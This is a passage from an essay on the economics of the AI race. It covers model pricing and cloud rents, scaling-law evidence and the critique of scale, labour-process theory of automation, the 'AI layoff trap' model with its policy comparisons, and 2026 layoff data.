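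Some writers expect the gap between open and closed models to grow. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicted that during 2026 closed models would leap ahead in directions that open ones were unlikely to follow. Srnicek, interviewed on The Blockchain Socialist's *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, also thought the gap might widen as training became more expensive. Raschka's estimate does not suggest much of a leap, though Epoch AI's figure is more consistent with one in specialised work.

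The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. Prices for a fixed level of ability fell much faster. Dubach calculates in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that, in about three years, the price of performance equal to GPT-4's fell from $30 to $0.10 per million tokens, the small units of text by which labs charge.

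AI firms may still be earning rents even though prices have fallen, because costs have fallen too. Alderson compares open-weight models to generic medicines. Once a generic is on sale, the original maker cuts the price of the old drug and earns its money from newer ones that nobody can copy yet. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz found that in July 2026 the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15 per cent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the cheapest was about 90 per cent cheaper. Customers may also be paying more in total. The OECD notes that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, use far more tokens per task than chatbots.

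Dubach writes that a business can change its AI model by editing two lines of code. Customers on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, seem to switch readily. Tunguz (2026) reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models handled 69.1 per cent of the tokens there in one week. But people choose OpenRouter because they want to switch, and cheap models have a larger share of tokens than of spending.

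The model layer also lacks the network effects that made earlier platforms so hard to leave. A chatbot, unlike a social network, mostly does not become more useful when one's friends join. Harvard D3, a business research institute, concludes that generative AI markets may stay open to competition longer than the web platform markets of the 2000s did. Srnicek's 2016 argument therefore applies less directly to the labs.

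Clouds hold their customers more firmly, mostly because the customers' data and software are already there. Rikap adds in *Intellectual monopolization* that cloud companies sell their services as black boxes, so customers can use the technology without learning how to replace it. The location of customers' data also matters to OpenAI, which has a joint service with Amazon for running its agents on Amazon's cloud, aimed at organisations that keep most of their data there (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*).

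Amazon reported an operating profit of $39.8 billion on cloud sales of $107.6 billion in 2024, a margin of 37 per cent, while its North American retail business had a margin of about 6 per cent. Nvidia's margin was higher than either, with net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, before share-based pay, was about 10 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

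A lab can earn far more than that on a finished model. In *Who Captures the Value If AI Inference Becomes Cheap?*, Les Barclays puts OpenAI's "compute margin" at about 70 per cent, meaning it keeps about 70 cents of each dollar customers pay after the cost of running the models. It must pay its staff and train the next model out of that money, and in 2025 those costs far exceeded its total revenue.

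The cloud's 37 per cent margin is not all rent. A cloud company with $300 of data centres and $100 of yearly sales needs $30 of profit to give its owners a 10 per cent return, so its first 30 per cent of margin is only ordinary profit. As the hyperscalers put more capital into data centres, the same margin contains less rent. They look more like Christophers's rentier than the labs do, but we cannot work out from the accounts alone how much of their profit comes from captive customers.

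### Do short leads refute the theory?

Short leads count heavily against one version of the theory, in which the lab with the best model soon becomes a monopolist. No lab has become one in the four years since ChatGPT. But short leads may help explain why the labs hurry.

If the $40 of yearly rent from the earlier example goes to whichever lab is ahead, and a lead lasts three months, each new model earns $10. A lab that releases four models a year at a cost of $8 each, and regains the lead each time, makes a profit of $8 a year. If it stops, it makes nothing. The shorter the lead, the more often the lab and any rival hoping to replace it must build a new model.

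Short leads also discourage testing, because a month of extra tests uses up a third of a three-month lead but only a twelfth of a one-year lead. The lead shrinks this way only when rivals are working independently, since they keep making progress while the lab tests. A follower that learns by copying the finished product cannot start until the model is out, so a lab that mainly feared copying would lose none of its lead by testing for longer. The argument therefore explains haste only if labs fear each other more than they fear imitators.

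However, income that disappears in three months is not rent as Christophers defines it, because competition ends it. The labs are closer to the innovator in Marx's workshop. For the model layer, then, the rent theory becomes the older explanation from competition, and mainly adds an account of who benefits. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the cloud companies are best placed to benefit, because every lab's demand for compute passes through them.

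The labs may still be racing for monopoly rents that do not exist yet. They could believe that a lead will become permanent, for example if the leader's AI starts to improve itself faster than rivals can follow, or if customers build their work around one lab's agents. Nobody can check the belief about self-improvement from today's market, but labs that expected customers to become locked in would visibly move into applications, where customers are harder for rivals to win away.

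*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes how labs now build and buy applications that compete with the start-ups that depend on their models. Shisa AI's *AI value chain* gives the example of Windsurf, which sold a coding assistant built on Anthropic's models. In mid-2025, while Windsurf was in talks to sell itself to OpenAI, Anthropic cut off its access while promoting its own coding product to the same customers. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI, which is an ordinary reason for refusing to supply a competitor. But the episode also showed how much power a lab has over businesses built on its model, even when other models are nearly as good.

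Rikap's theory explains short leads most easily. *Intellectual monopolies as a new pattern of innovation and technological regime* (Rikap 2024) seeks to explain why very large established firms can exist alongside many firms that enter and fail, using evidence from pharmaceuticals and information technology. On this view, if stable power lies with the cloud companies, we should expect rapid turnover among the labs. But the theory then risks fitting any outcome, because a long lead would make a lab an intellectual monopoly and a short one would put it in the unstable periphery. It would count against the theory if the labs stopped depending on the big cloud companies. So far they have become less dependent on any one of them, but they still rent most of their compute from the same small group.

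The theory also implies that a company that earns mainly cloud rents should be in less of a hurry to release its own models than a frontier lab. If Anthropic spends an extra two months testing a model, it may lose customers to OpenAI. Amazon loses much less, because some of those customers will use OpenAI's technology on Amazon's cloud instead, and Amazon can collect rents from either lab. Amazon's best open model trailed by six months while its spending on data centres kept rising. This fits the theory, but the same would be true of a company that was trying hard to catch up and failing.

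## Why the industry bets on ever larger models

Cloud companies can collect rents on compute only while the labs keep wanting more of it. The labs want more because their models have improved in a fairly regular way with more training computation, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Some critics think chip ownership also explains much of the industry's faith in size.

### What ten times the compute buys

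In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers measure how badly it does this by its loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69. At 10 per cent, the loss would be 2.30.

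Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased model size, training text and compute. A model's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered very little. Kaplan and his co-author Dario Amodei were then at OpenAI and now help run Anthropic.

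In their formula, the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and twice the compute cuts it by only about 3 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

That formula has since been replaced. It put no lower limit on the loss, although no model could predict every word a writer will choose. Later researchers added a floor and treated only the loss above it as reducible. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found an exponent of about 0.3 for the reducible part, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), so ten times the compute roughly halves that part. The two formulas are easy to confuse because they give similar results over a moderate range. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that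 nearly every study that leaves out the floor gets an exponent of about 0.05. The table compares the two formulas for a loss that starts at 2.5 and has a floor of 1.9.

| Training compute | Loss with no floor (exponent 0.05) | Loss with a floor (exponent 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 times | 2.23 | 2.20 |
| 100 times | 1.99 | 2.05 |
| 1,000 times | 1.77 | 1.98 |

Either way, each tenfold increase reduces the loss by less than the last. But developers can forecast the reduction, at least over the range in which the curve holds. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. This helps explain race behaviour 1, because a lab that commits billions of dollars to compute ahead of revenue can roughly predict the loss its model will reach. It is much less able to predict what the model will be worth.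 Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, points out that scaling laws reliably predict only the pretraining loss, not how well the finished model will perform.

### The case against bigger-is-better

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and compute that a few technology corporations controlled, rather than from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Whittaker thought this gave the companies power over the direction of AI and over the universities that study it, and compared that power with the influence the military once had over science.

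In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) describe how the preference for scale sustains itself. Researchers define the best model by its scores on a handful of benchmarks, and more compute has become the preferred way to raise a score. Reviewers then ask for large experiments, which most university labs cannot afford without help from industry. Researchers who depend on that help have less reason to challenge the companies that provide it. The companies have a commercial reason to keep the field focused on scale, because that focus protects firms that already have compute and customers. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) describes a similar loop between benchmarks, financial incentives and exaggerated research claims.

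Varoquaux and colleagues accept that scale is useful in some cases but argue that it gets too much focus. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes from their work that developers should neither scale up by default nor always avoid it.

The critique makes three claims that could be true or false separately: scale does not produce the gains, the field neglected other methods, and scale keeps rivals out. The critics do not agree on the first. In 2021, Whittaker attributed the advances to concentrated data and compute, which implies that these resources worked. In 2025, Whittaker and two co-authors set out to refute the assumption that greater scale improves performance.

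### Does scale produce the gains?

Varoquaux and colleagues plot performance against size or training time for six kinds of task, from medical imaging to language, and find that it levels off. On the tabular data that businesses typically keep, methods built from decision trees beat neural networks and run much faster. In one study, a simple statistical model predicted seizure outcomes in epilepsy as well as deep learning did. These examples show that many narrow tasks do not need a large model. They are weaker evidence about general models, partly because scores on a benchmark with a maximum of 100 per cent have to level off however good the models become.

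The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues against scale for language models themselves. Hooker's earlier paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), asked whether bigger is always better, and *On the Slow Death of Scaling* gives examples in which it is not. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, but parameter count is not the same as compute. By the usual estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much text as a 176-billion-parameter one would use the same compute.

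OpenAI has since published better evidence on frontier models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code that it kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively, so a modest improvement in prediction accompanied a very large improvement in ability.

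Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with a curve that shows Anthropic's loss falling too.

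Steady growth in compute would not by itself produce such a sudden acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of research and a backlog of available compute at once. A rough calculation is consistent with this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. With the old exponent of 0.05, that growth would lower the loss by about 7 per cent a year, from 0.99 in 2022 to about 0.75 four years later, close to the 0.76 that OpenAI reached. The match is partly luck, since the exponent comes from web text and the growth rate from the whole industry. Better data and methods also lowered the loss, so compute does not explain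 all of the improvement.

The flat stretch before 2026 supports the critics more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On this reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing set tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which may explain part of the flatness but does not affect the difference between those two scores.

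Evidence from other developers supports this. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Among models with the same pretraining loss, ability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent, so about half of the progress in these models came from something other than better pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also attributes the faster progress since 2023 mainly to reasoning models.

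Reinforcement learning also needs a great deal of compute, so compute still matters. But larger pretraining runs may not be the only way to improve models. The evidence supports the view that scale is one of several causes of the gains.

### Which methods did the field neglect?

The labs pursued some alternatives to larger pretraining runs. OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning during the years when pretraining stalled, and the labs also improved their data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth of a frontier run, and they expect data quality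 to matter less for larger models.

Patel and Han also think the factor of 3.7 understates what research on model design achieved. Training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory as they grow, and the research mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, gains a larger advantage with scale over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017. Most of the smaller improvements they tested gave the same benefit at every scale and together came to less than a factor of ten. The move to Transformers and a better division of compute between model size and the amount of text, which both help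 more at larger scales, account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured logarithmically. That figure is an extrapolation, since their own models had at most 29 million parameters.

These results make it hard to separate the effect of scale from that of clever methods, because many of the cleverest methods made scaling more effective. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that companies with more compute benefited more from these methods than smaller companies did.

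Cheap Chinese training fits the same pattern. Alexander describes how DeepSeek matched or beat one of OpenAI's models in January 2025 with a much smaller cluster of chips, which cut Nvidia's market value by $593 billion. Yet DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, so the company had found a cheaper way to build a very large model. Richer rivals can use the same method on a larger scale. Varoquaux and colleagues expect greater efficiency to increase total use, a rebound effect, and the hyperscalers' spending has kept rising since DeepSeek's release.

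The claim of neglect is more convincing for problems that the frontier labs have little reason to work on. Varoquaux and colleagues list several that do not depend on scale, including estimating the uncertainty of predictions, distinguishing cause from correlation, and making a model's workings understandable. They add that machine-learning conferences have usually confined application-driven work to less prestigious workshops. But nobody knows how much further these fields would have progressed with more money and attention. Companies outside AI also still use simple statistical models and decision trees more than any other kind.

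### Who can afford frontier research

The evidence that scale excludes people is strongest for universities. In 2019, computing clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips were rare. By 2025, Colossus, the cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000, according to Alexander. Varoquaux and colleagues put the price of Nvidia's H100 chip at up to $40,000. At that top price, 200,000 chips would cost $8 billion, not counting the building and the electricity.

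Varoquaux and colleagues cite research showing that purely academic teams became less common in compute-intensive fields, especially work on foundation models, as this divide opened. The share of new American computer science PhDs who specialised in AI rose from 10.2 per cent in 2010 to 19.1 per cent in 2021, while fewer of them stayed in universities. AI start-ups also depend on the large companies, and as much as 80 to 90 per cent of the money they raise in early funding rounds can go to cloud providers.

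Scale has been much less effective at keeping out well-funded companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were once newcomers, and the OECD's count of developers with competitive models rose from two to eight in three years. The labs also have to bear the expense of scale, which protects them only from rivals that find it harder to raise money. Cloud companies have a clearer interest in scale because they sell compute to any lab that enters the market. This claim explains why cloud companies would welcome ever larger models better than why a lab would choose to build them.

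### When a method works and also suits its owners

A method can succeed because it works and still spread faster because it suits the companies that control the money. Alexander, writing from the left, gives this kind of account of AI. The improvements in AI models are real, and their source makes this "a technological race where large-scale and long-term investment matters". The approach also emerged because it fit what the big platform companies needed and could already do. Google's engineers designed the Transformer, which can process text in parallel across many chips, and Google had the chips. The result is a Marxist concentration of capital in fewer hands, and explaining it doesn't require assuming that the companies fooled anyone about scale. Alexander expects other methods to emerge, some of which will depend less on past investment.

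The capital-accumulation account of the race is stronger if scale brings real gains. In Marx's workshop example, competition forces rivals to adopt a new method only because it cuts costs. If scale brought no gains, a lab that refused to spend on it would save money and eventually beat the labs that did. The critics would then have to explain the continued spending by investors' enthusiasm or herd behaviour.

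One way to separate the two influences is to look at people who had no stake in favouring scale. Graduate students built AlexNet, the image-recognition system that began the present era in 2012, with a few graphics chips. It beat systems that had used tens of thousands of ordinary processors, so its success owed little to owning the most hardware. More recently, American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to advanced chips. DeepSeek had good reason to look for a method that didn't need scale, but it still built a very large model. Both cases suggest that scale works, though DeepSeek was also trying to match competitors who had already set the standard.

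Another test is how companies react when scaling stops improving results. OpenAI's shift towards reinforcement learning suggests that it chooses methods by their results, since a company interested only in keeping rivals out would have had less reason to change course. But the new method also favoured companies with a lot of compute, so this is weak evidence. If a lab found a method that worked as well on cheap hardware and declined to use it, that would be stronger evidence of a wish to keep rivals out, but no such case is publicly known.

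The most direct way to test a neglected method is to give it the same budget as a favoured one, and small experiments are a poor substitute. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. In the example, the design saves 10 per cent of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A university that could afford only the smaller run might reasonably abandon the idea. Methods that nobody has tried at scale could also prove much more efficient there, but the organisations able to test them mostly already have a method that suits them.

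Labs could supply part of the missing evidence without running new experiments. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against the compute used to train each model instead of against the date. This chart would show how each reduction in loss compared with what the extra compute alone should have produced, and therefore how much came from better data and methods.

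## The race to automate cognitive work

Each generation of models costs more to train, so the labs need customers who will spend far more than people usually spend on software. A company might pay $100,000 a year for an employee and $2,000 for the software that employee uses. A lab that sells the work itself, rather than just better software, can compete for the $100,000 as well as the $2,000. Labour-process theorists, who study how employers organise work and make it cheaper, have spent fifty years investigating the origins of machines that do employees' work.

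### Dividing work, then automating it

The American Marxist Harry Braverman started the modern debate with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Much of the book concerns scientific management, the system that the engineer Frederick Taylor promoted in the early twentieth century. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, lists the three principles Braverman found in it. Managers collect workers' knowledge and turn it into rules. They move planning from the workshop to an office. They then use their monopoly of that knowledge to control each step of the work. A craft worker both plans and does the work, but this system splits the two into separate jobs, and the people who only do the work are cheaper and easier to replace.

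Braverman took the arithmetic from Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century mathematician who designed mechanical computers. Suppose a job needs two hours of skilled work and six hours of routine work, and that skilled people earn $60 an hour and others $20. A skilled worker who does the whole job costs $480. If the employer gives the routine work to a lower-paid worker, the job costs $240. The routine work is now a separate, simple task with a known price, so it is easy to see what a machine would have to do and what that machine would be worth. A machine that does the routine work for $2 an hour cuts the cost of the job to $132.

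The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli applied this idea to AI in *The Eye of the Master* (2023). He argues that people first divide a task among themselves and engineers then build a machine that copies the division, rather than inventing a machine and then looking for a use. A loom copied one kind of work, but a large model learns from text, code and images that people produced while doing almost every kind, so it can imitate the organisation of collective labour as a whole. Pasquinelli describes machine learning as "the automation of automation" because engineers no longer have to design a new machine for each task.

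The theory explains well why one model can do parts of so many jobs, but it is less clear what evidence would count against it. Pasquinelli also writes that all knowledge is a division of labour in a broad sense. If so, a library also encodes the division of labour.

His claim that employers automate where wages are high and workers resist most is easier to check. Programmers, whose work the labs have automated furthest, are well paid, but few belong to unions. Code is also unusually easy to automate because a computer can test whether it runs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service, where workers are not known for militancy. Hollywood's screenwriters, who have a reputation for militancy, went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI.

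Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff extend the argument in *Inhuman Power* (2019), suggesting that AI could become a "means of cognition", a general condition of production that every industry relies on, like electricity. They also consider AGI that could do whatever a human worker can. Marx treated the capacity to work for a wage as something only people have, so a machine with that capacity would upset his theory, including his account of what happens to profit when machines replace workers. Liu's *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (2025) cites the book for the possibility that such a system would make humans completely redundant.

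### Why labs measure themselves against paid work

OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that the "powerful AI" he expected would carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would. OpenAI has also turned its definition into a test, the GDPval benchmark (2025), which uses tasks from 44 occupations that the company chose partly by their contribution to total wages.

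Labour-process theory explains why this measure suits a company with something to sell. Employers have already described the tasks, separated them and priced them, so a lab can tell a buyer exactly what its model replaces. Pasquinelli argues that measurement usually comes before automation. He notes that Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist who built an early neural network in the 1950s, borrowed its mathematics from mental testing.

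The timing counts against a purely commercial explanation, though. OpenAI adopted its definition when it was a nonprofit with no products or investors, so investors' demands cannot have produced it. Labs also define AGI differently. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that counts tasks people value for social or artistic reasons as well as economic ones. Google could fund its AGI research from advertising, so it had less need to define AGI as something an employer would buy.

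The labs' sales also fit the idea to different degrees. In 2025, about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, while about 70 per cent of OpenAI's recurring revenue came from people paying for ChatGPT, according to press reports at the time. Some of those subscribers use it at work, but many use it for homework or a letter to the landlord, which rarely replaces paid work. Business demand is growing slowly. Lichtenberg reports that 25.0 per cent of American workplaces used AI in the latest reading of a Census Bureau survey, up 0.4 percentage points, and that over 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms did.

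### The AI layoff trap

Employers that automate to save wages may also be laying off one another's customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms would keep automating even if they foresaw this.

In their model, several identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to give to AI. Four quantities matter:

- *s* is the saving on each automated task, the wage minus the cost of the AI.
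- *l* is the demand loss, the spending that the firms' industry loses for each automated task.
- *N* is the number of firms.
- *k* is friction, which makes each further task harder to automate than the last.

Suppose a task pays a worker $1 and AI can do it for 30 cents, so *s* is 70 cents. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost income from a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other 70 cents on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses 35 cents of sales, which is *l*. If five firms share the industry's sales equally, the firm that automated the task loses only 7 cents of this, and its rivals lose the other 28.

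With a friction of 1, automating the next task costs a firm 10 cents when it has automated 10 per cent of its tasks, 20 cents at 20 per cent, and so on. The firm gains 70 cents from each task it automates and loses 7 cents, its share of the 35 cents that the five firms lose between them. It therefore stops at 63 per cent, where automating the next task costs 63 cents. If the five firms decided together, they would count the whole 35-cent loss and stop at 35 per cent. In general, each firm automates a share of (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k*, while the share that maximises their joint profit is (*s* − *l*)/*k*.

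The model's profit formula gives the following results for the same example, compared with a situation in which nobody automates.

| Share one firm automates | Share its four rivals automate | Change in the firm's profit, per task |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | +6.1 cents |
| 63% | 35% | +10.0 cents |
| 35% | 63% | −1.7 cents |
| 63% | 63% | +2.2 cents |

Each firm's dominant strategy is to automate 63 per cent, but when all of them do so, they lose almost two thirds of the gain they could have had. Workers do even worse, since their total income falls by 44 per cent instead of about 25. Because firms lose too, the result doesn't depend on sympathy for the people dismissed.

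More competition widens the gap. A monopolist would stop at 35 per cent, because all the lost sales would be its own. Two firms would each automate 52.5 per cent, and a very large number of firms would approach 70 per cent. Better AI also widens the gap if it raises output as well as cutting costs. Each firm then automates to take sales from the others, but these gains cancel out when all do the same. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that customers would still benefit from the lower prices.

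In the model, firms caught in the trap buy 80 per cent more AI than they would if they could agree on how much to buy. The model contains no AI labs, but it implies that part of the prize they race for comes from competition among their customers, whereas the race games take the size of the prize as given.

### Which policies fail

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies. The table applies their formulas to the example of five firms.

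| Policy | Share each firm automates | Share that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| A universal basic income, or a tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
| Retraining that lets displaced workers recover 60% of lost income | 66% | 50% |
| Giving all profits to workers | 58% | 35% |
| A pact among three of the five firms | 49% in the pact, 63% outside | 35% |
| A tax of 28 cents on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

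A basic income and a profits tax fail because they change how much money a firm has without changing what it gains from automating one more task. Retraining narrows the gap but raises the amount of automation, since dismissals do less damage to sales. A pact among all five firms would work if they kept to it, but each would gain by cheating, and rivals cannot easily see how much work a firm has automated. The automation tax works because it charges each firm for the 28 cents in sales that its rivals lose.

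The paper's abstract says that "only" such a tax can solve the problem. That is a little too strong by the paper's own reasoning, because the gap also closes if displaced workers recover all their lost income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because workers displaced in earlier waves suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. They also warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

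The model has one industry, one period and identical firms. According to the paper, a more realistic version would mostly make the problem look worse. With several industries, for example, layoffs in one would reduce sales in all the others. But assuming a single industry can also overstate the problem. Call-centre workers spend almost nothing on call centres, so a demand loss of 35 cents is plausible only if the "industry" is most of the economy. In that case, the money that firms pay for AI should also count toward demand. In the basic model that money disappears, whereas real labs spend it on engineers, chips and buildings.

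Owners don't spend their profits in the industry either, until an extension of the model lets them spend some. If they spent half of their profits there, firms in the example would still automate 58 per cent. David Ricardo worried about the same thing two centuries ago. As Liu explains, he thought machinery could cause lasting unemployment unless capitalists spent their extra income in ways that employed people, such as hiring servants. Marx, on Liu's reading, thought mass unemployment unlikely under capitalism, because displaced workers' wages would fall until someone hired them.

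### Marx in conventional language

John Ganz, who writes the newsletter Unpopular Front, reads the paper as Marx's concept of coercive competition "put in the language of conventional economics". Each firm must adopt the technology to avoid falling behind, and together the firms undermine the market they all depend on. He qualifies this by noting that the danger in the paper, a fall in consumer spending, is closer to Keynes's worry than to Marx's argument about labour and profit, and that the firms' behaviour also resembles Crotty's coerced investment. He finds a tax too timid and would prefer some social control over investment. The abstract he quotes makes a more modest case for the tax, without the word "only".

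The payoffs have a structure similar to Marx's account, but the pressure on firms is weaker. Marx's capitalist adopts a new method to earn extra profit before rivals catch up, and the slowest firms go out of business. In the basic layoff model, a firm that holds back alone loses 1.7 cents a task but survives, and no rival undercuts it. It automates because doing so is more profitable whatever the others do. The version in which AI also raises output is closer to Marx, because firms in it take customers from one another.

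Ganz writes that competition leaves bosses no choice, since their bankers would object if they stopped making profits. That may be true of a company with thin margins and large debts. But a profitable company in the model automates too much because others bear the damage, and "coercion" is a poor description of that.

### What companies have cut so far

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. The number of cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month.

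| Month in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The AI figure for November comes from a Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), which gives a total of 142,393 AI job cuts for January to November, or 21 per cent of all cuts. That is 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, but still less than one in a thousand American jobs. The firm's own account, Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, shows that cuts of all kinds fell by 41 per cent over the same period and hiring plans rose by 36 per cent. More than half of the fall was in government, which had cut far more jobs in 2025. Technology companies cut 16 per cent more jobs than a year earlier.

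November's cuts came from a wider range of employers. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. According to Lichtenberg, they also estimated in June that AI was cutting about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, and they find weaker job growth and higher unemployment where more firms use AI. But building data centres had raised construction employment by 319,000 above its trend since 2022. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few of the designers and customer-service workers whom AI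 displaces are likely to get them. For now, the race has probably created more jobs through its spending than its products have eliminated.

Many people doubt that AI is the real reason for the job cuts companies blame on it, and critics call this misattribution "AI washing". *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) describes how the Australian airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts as part of an AI overhaul while moving some corporate work overseas. A union accused it of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are therefore an unreliable measure of what AI can do. They also leave out some of its effects, because companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave have no cuts to announce.

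A third possibility is that companies cut staff to pay for AI. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), an article by the researcher Mark Ma, reports a study of hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years. Announcements of AI investment and AI-related layoffs rose together, and some companies dismissed people first to free money for AI. Share prices barely moved on average when companies announced the layoffs. If managers blamed AI to impress investors, it mostly didn't work, although shares in the payments company Block jumped after it cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff.

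The article's headline figure comes from a different study, by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, in which about 90 per cent of executives said AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. Cutting staff before the gains arrive makes more sense as coerced investment, funded by savings on wages, than as a response to what AI can already do. It is also a risky way to raise productivity. Ma's team found that employees' comments about AI on the review site Glassdoor were much more negative than their other comments, and that firms where workers felt better about AI tended to be more productive, though either could be causing the other.

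None of this yet amounts to the layoff trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say its distinguishing sign would be mass layoffs and falling profits at the same time, and that layoffs have not reached the necessary scale. They say their model describes a weakness in the economy, not a current crisis.

### AI that does AI research

The labs have automated their own work faster than almost anyone else's. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated in September, from ratings by its own models, that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

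The code figures partly fit Braverman's separation of planning from doing, since engineers increasingly direct and review the work while the model does it. But these engineers hardly count as deskilled, because they gave up writing the code and kept the planning, which in Braverman's factories moved from the workers to a manager. The research figure is more worrying for them. If Claude leads a project, it does some of the planning too, leaving people to supervise.

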